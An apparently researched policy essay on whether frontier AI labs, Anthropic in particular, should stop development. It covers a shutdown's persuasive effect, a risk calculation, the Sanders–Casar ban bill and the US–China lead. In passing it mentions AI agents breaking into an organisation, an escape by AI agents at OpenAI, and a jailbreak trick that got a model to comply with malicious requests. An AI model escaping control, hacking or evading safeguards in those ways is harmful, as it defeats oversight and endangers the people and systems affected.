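If Anthropic went out of business, suppliers such as Google and Amazon could use the computing power it left behind to train their own models. One of Dickens's readers expected the government to demand the model weights, chips and research for national security, then hand them to another military contractor. Another reader put the odds of that at about even and doubted that the government could build AI as well as the labs do. A company that wanted to slow the field would therefore do better to stay in business, keep its weights and use its chips for safety work.

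### Whether a shutdown would persuade anyone

Dickens mainly argues that a shutdown would get attention that safety reports don't. When a company publishes a report on catastrophic risks and then releases the model anyway, politicians can reasonably conclude that the danger isn't urgent. A company that gave up a business worth hundreds of billions of dollars would be harder to dismiss. Some labs say they would slow down together, and a shutdown would also show them that somebody was willing to go first.

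Several readers thought the public would draw a different conclusion. People might say Anthropic had quit because it was losing, or that it was surrendering to a White House that wanted to destroy it. One reader imagined the chief executive of a rival, "EvilAI", telling investors that AI was now so powerful that a competitor had shut itself down, and that EvilAI had a new technique for handling the technology safely.

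Anthropic has raised a record sum from investors since June, so stopping would no longer make it look like a company that had lost. The imaginary rival's sales pitch is harder to answer, because customers would need another supplier, and the companies least worried about the risks would be the most eager to serve them.

The events of September give some idea of how a public exit might work. Alberto, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, thought Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic had made safety fears mainstream. If one researcher can do that, a whole company could presumably do more. But accidents had already moved some politicians. Senator Bernie Sanders had announced a bill to ban superintelligence five days before Coxon spoke out, and his office justified it by citing the summer's hacking incidents. The president, whose signature any law would normally need, rejected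 a slowdown even when the heads of several leading labs asked for one.

A permanent exit also gives up a useful threat. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, a firm holds back partly because its rival would start racing again if the firm cheated. A company that has dismissed its researchers can't start again, so its rivals no longer have to worry about how it will respond. If it stopped training but kept its staff, it could still make its restraint depend on whether its rivals held back too.

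### Staff who leave

Employees could stop even if their company didn't. One of Dickens's readers thought that most of the benefit of a shutdown would come from researchers refusing to make models more capable. The reader argued that few people understand the work well, so a refusal by Anthropic's researchers alone would noticeably slow progress.

It matters where departing researchers go next. *It's time for safety conscious researchers to leave Anthropic*, an April Fools' post on the Effective Altruism Forum, urges worried staff to quit and found a safer lab. A nonprofit board with the power to dismiss the chief executive would supervise the lab, and a big technology company would supply its computing power. OpenAI used to have this structure, and the joke is that people have tried all of it before. Shane Legg, who wrote his doctoral thesis on superintelligence, helped found DeepMind before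 OpenAI and Anthropic existed. The founders of all three labs wanted more careful AI, but each new lab added a competitor.

Joe Benton joined METR rather than another lab after he left Anthropic, but one person who resigns is easy to replace. OpenAI's staff had far more influence in 2023, when most of them threatened to leave together. Employees who wanted to stop a dangerous training run could make the same threat, provided they were willing to quit without joining another lab.

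### Whether competition for money selects the leaders

Some critics think a developer's good intentions can't last long while it competes at the frontier. Training frontier models takes more money than donors will give, so developers depend on investors and suppliers of computing power. These backers want a return and can take their money, their chips and sometimes the staff elsewhere. A developer that gives up too much profit for safety therefore falls behind. Those that keep up behave like profit-maximising companies, whatever their founders wanted, and their unusual legal structures survive only while they cost investors little.

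OpenAI's history fits this argument well, but Anthropic's fits it less well because investors bought its shares despite its costly choices. Safe Superintelligence also raised billions without selling anything, so investors don't always demand quick profits.

But investors may have been willing to fund Anthropic because they expected its sacrifices to stay small, and so far none has made it lose its place at the frontier. A better test would be whether a developer that fell clearly behind because of its caution could still raise the money to catch up, but no leading lab has yet deliberately taken that risk.

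### Who should decide when to stop

Anthropic's founders would lose a lot of money by stopping. In November Amodei wrote that he believed it was possible to build AI safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This condition for stopping is very hard to meet, because he could believe safe AI is possible in principle and still think his own company, at its present speed, was likely to get it wrong.

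Dickens asks developers who would stop later, but not now, what conditions would make them stop, how anyone would know those conditions had arrived, and why anyone should expect the developers to follow through. Anthropic's first scaling policy was a partial answer, but in February 2026 the company dropped its promise to pause.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI thinks outsiders should ignore Anthropic's essays and judge the company by what it does. Common Dreams quotes his complaint that Anthropic has used its power to support "exactly one federal bill", which it drafted itself and which did little of what Amodei's November essay recommends. Bullock suggests writing the strong bill the essay describes and asking Anthropic to say publicly whether it supports that bill.

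The founders could be right even though they have something to gain. Their critics can have interests too, since every other lab would benefit if Anthropic stopped. Even an independent judge would have trouble assessing the danger. Common Dreams reports that Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, researchers at the AI Futures Project, believe nobody can reliably determine how dangerous a model might become. They raised this objection to Amodei's plan to approve models one at a time, which they feared would let companies keep developing AI dangerously with official approval. The problem applies equally to a company that plans to stop once its models become too dangerous.

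A developer could avoid part of this problem by choosing events that are easy to recognise. It might promise to stop training for a year if its agents broke into another organisation again, and let METR announce whether that had happened. Such a promise wouldn't cover every danger, but the people who gain from continuing would no longer decide whether the condition had been met.

### "Someone else will build it"

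Companies usually answer calls to stop by saying that somebody else would build the same thing. This is a reasonable expectation, because if ten developers each judge whether a step is safe, the one with the lowest estimate of the danger will take it, even if the other nine are right to hold back. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) applies it to superintelligence. The developer that goes first should also worry, because its willingness to go further than everyone else suggests that it may have underestimated the danger.

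Even if somebody else will certainly build powerful AI, it doesn't follow that the careful developer should stay. A simple calculation, which none of the sources makes, shows what else matters. Let *r* be the chance of catastrophe if the careful developer leaves and a rival builds the technology. If it stays, the result depends on three more numbers:

- *p* is the chance that the careful developer is first.
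- *c* is how much safer it is than its rivals, so 50% means that it halves the risk when it wins.
- *a* is how much its presence raises the risk from every developer, because they all hurry more.

The risk if it stays is then

r(1 + a)(1 − pc)

and staying is better when *pc* is greater than *a*/(1 + *a*). The starting risk, *r*, has dropped out of that condition. People who disagree about how dangerous AI is can therefore still agree about whether the developer should stay.

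All the numbers in the table are invented. In every row, the risk if the developer leaves is 20%.

| | Chance of being first (*p*) | How much safer (*c*) | Extra risk from hurry (*a*) | Risk if it stays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 30% | 50% | 10% | 18.7% |
| More likely to be first | 60% | 50% | 10% | 15.4% |
| Less likely to be first | 10% | 50% | 10% | 20.9% |
| Only a little safer | 30% | 20% | 10% | 20.7% |
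| Hurries the field more | 30% | 50% | 20% | 20.4% |
| Completely safe, but hurries the field a lot | 30% | 100% | 50% | 21.0% |

The calculation assumes that somebody else will build it, yet leaving is still the better choice in four of the six rows. The effect on the field's speed matters most, because hurry raises the risk whoever wins, while a developer's own care helps only if that developer wins. Starting from the first row, adding ten percentage points of hurry raises the risk by 1.7 points. Adding ten points to *p* lowers it by 1.1 points, and adding ten to *c* lowers it by 0.7.

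This is why Anthropic's race to the top matters so much. If rivals copy its precautions, their models become safer too, which offsets some of the harm from the hurry. If the benefit of the example is greater than that harm, *a* is negative, and the developer should stay even if it will probably never be first. Amodei believes the benefit is greater, while Mowshowitz believes the opposite.

A public exit could also change the remaining risk. In the starting case, leaving would be as good as staying if the announcement led governments or rivals to cut that risk by just 6.5%, from 20% to 18.7%. Leaving would be worse than the table shows if the developer's staff and chips went to a less careful lab.

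Gan's model gives a rough idea of how much an exit would slow the others, although in the model every lab adds to the danger, not just the winner. When one of three equal labs leaves, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 53%. A lab with a one-in-three chance of being first would have to be 88% safer than the others to justify staying. But when one of five labs leaves, the chance stays at 81%, because the remaining four still race at almost full speed. So joining the race was probably more harmful when there were only a few serious competitors, and one company can now do less good by leaving.

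Some critics reject this kind of calculation altogether. They think nobody may build something that could kill everyone just because someone else otherwise would. The calculation can't settle that moral question, but it does show that a developer that justifies its work by its consequences has to estimate its effect on its rivals, which is much harder than pointing out that they exist.

### The Sanders–Casar bill

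A law could stop all the American labs at once. In September Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that developers would then have to submit plans before building an advanced system and get approval before releasing it to the public.

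The bill would allow prison sentences of up to 20 years for individuals and what it calls the "corporate death penalty" for companies. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* explains that this means forcing a company to dissolve and permanently stop doing business.

The bill's sponsors, Sanders and Casar, narrowed their definition of superintelligence within three weeks. Their summary from early September, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included any system that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, and critics could have argued that this covered models already on sale. According to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, the version of 23 September covers only systems that exceed human abilities across most domains or could destroy or disempower humanity.

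The bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which, according to Roll Call, include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people, or to modify their own functions. Tests of Claude's knowledge of biological weapons and GPT-6.1 Astra's honesty suggest that some existing models might meet that description. Casar says the bill wouldn't pause all AI, but the new department would have to decide how much deception or help with weapons is enough for a system to be banned.

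Sen. Bernie Sanders wants to hold the companies to their promises. His office's *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* cites earlier promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or pause if they couldn't operate safely, and says none of them has taken meaningful steps to back them up. That claim was too sweeping even then, since OpenAI had paused some training in August. But the companies kept the right to decide when their promises applied, and the bill would take that right away.

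Some people who work at the labs support the ban. The *Los Angeles Times* article "Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence" (2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself. Scholz thinks the current path will most likely end in an existential catastrophe.

Other critics of the labs were more hesitant. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors but told Roll Call that a "more measured approach" was necessary. Seven weeks later, his group joined the nonprofits' lawsuit to halt development.

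The bill was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, and even if a later Congress passed it, Trump could veto it. It is still a useful test of the companies' argument. A lab that keeps building only because its American competitors would continue should welcome a ban that stops them too. It would need another reason to oppose the ban, such as the benefits of AI or competition from abroad.

### Estimates of the lead over China

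Amodei gives both reasons. He calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. In *2028*, a policy paper published in May 2026, Anthropic describes its fear that AI could let governments carry out surveillance and repression without the people they have always needed to do it. It also fears that the first country to get a model like Mythos could use it to break into its rivals' infrastructure.

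In May, Anthropic estimated that American models were at least several months ahead of the best Chinese ones. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* puts the gap at "several months or more". Hacking ability gives a rough check on these estimates, since Anthropic had its first Mythos-class model about eight months before it warned that China's GLM-5.3 had nearly caught up in that area. The gap may be larger or smaller in other fields.

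The leading American labs are closer to one another. Amodei says they are rarely more than a few months apart. In September Alberto thought that Anthropic and OpenAI had pulled ahead and that other companies would struggle to catch up, but two months later Google claimed first place for coding agents.

These gaps weaken the China argument as a reply to Dickens. If Anthropic stopped, OpenAI or Google would probably lead instead, and neither is an authoritarian state. Chinese labs would take the lead only if all the American labs stopped for longer than their lead over China. The argument is therefore mainly an objection to a national ban like the one Sanders and Casar want.

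Even then, a lead of eight months would let the United States pause for several months without falling behind, but not for years. Casar defends a domestic pause by saying that no other industry relies on companies' own tolerance for risk. That is a good argument against self-regulation, but it doesn't address what would happen if China carried on. Sanders's answer is that Trump should negotiate with China's president, Xi Jinping, as Ronald Reagan did with Mikhail Gorbachev over nuclear weapons.

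### Export controls and the use of a lead

Anthropic wants to extend the American lead by restricting China's access to advanced chips. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for the company, called chip access the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. Anthropic's May paper cites an analysis projecting that Huawei would produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The paper argues that Chinese labs have kept up partly by evading the restrictions and by training their models on the outputs of American ones. Anthropic thinks the US might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if Washington closed both routes.

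A lead of that length would cover the extra year or two that Amodei says could greatly reduce the danger. Anthropic also argues that a close race would push companies in both countries to release models sooner and make governments reluctant to regulate. Export controls could therefore support a slowdown if the United States used the time for safety.

Rendall and colleagues discuss a similar plan by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who wanted the United States to build a "healthy lead" and use part of it for safety. They object that he assumed China would not start a preventive war to stop this and that Washington would care enough about safety to give up speed. They also note that an American monopoly on superintelligence could help a dictator within the United States. In September, according to Common Dreams, Trump told the United Nations, "We will only encourage superintelligence,"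 which supports their doubt about Washington.

Anthropic also claims in its paper that American labs are more careful, reporting that only three of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluations by the previous year. In an American government test, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get past its safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models. These differences are large, but they concern misuse and openness, and don't show which country's labs would be better at keeping control of a superintelligent system. The largest known escape by AI agents happened at OpenAI.

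### Whether naming a rival creates a race

China may not be in the race to superintelligence that Americans describe. Rendall and colleagues find little public sign that it is, and note that neither China nor the United States has imposed the secrecy and technology controls of the early nuclear arms race. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of such a race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Some of those actors work for technology companies that would gain from public money or lighter regulation. But if Chinese leaders come to believe that the United States is racing for permanent dominance, they may decide that they must race too.

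Brookings describes Chinese programmes that aim mainly to use AI in factories, hospitals, schools and government. This fits the view that Beijing has other priorities, but it doesn't rule out a race. Chinese labs keep producing models close to the frontier, so the government could change its aims quickly. Any secret programme would also be hard to detect from public statements.

In its paper, Anthropic tries to avoid the problem by calling the contest a competition and warning that "race" wrongly suggests a finish line. This weakens its own case, because without a finish line a country that falls a few months behind can catch up, and a short pause is less dangerous than the company implies. But if the first country to automate AI research could pull away for good, there is something like a finish line. Mowshowitz supports export controls but thinks Amodei's strongly adversarial language makes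 a good outcome less likely.

China is less likely to trust a proposal to slow down AI development when it comes with a plan to keep China behind. After Amodei's September essay, the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper that Alberto quotes, called his plan an attempt "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". The complaint had some basis, because Amodei wanted to keep the export controls during negotiations.

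The American and Chinese governments have at least started to talk. After Xi's visit in September, the White House announced a hotline for reporting AI incidents and, according to Reuters, a regular dialogue. The hotline might prevent one government from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it doesn't slow AI development. Representative Ro Khanna told Roll Call that the United States urgently needed an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards".

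Inspectors would have a harder job than they did with nuclear weapons, because they can't count an AI system's abilities the way they count missiles. Rendall and colleagues also expect better algorithms to eventually let developers build dangerous systems with ordinary hardware. They think joint safety research might succeed even if limits on development fail. If both countries learned how to keep advanced AI under control, whichever built it first would be more likely to do so safely.
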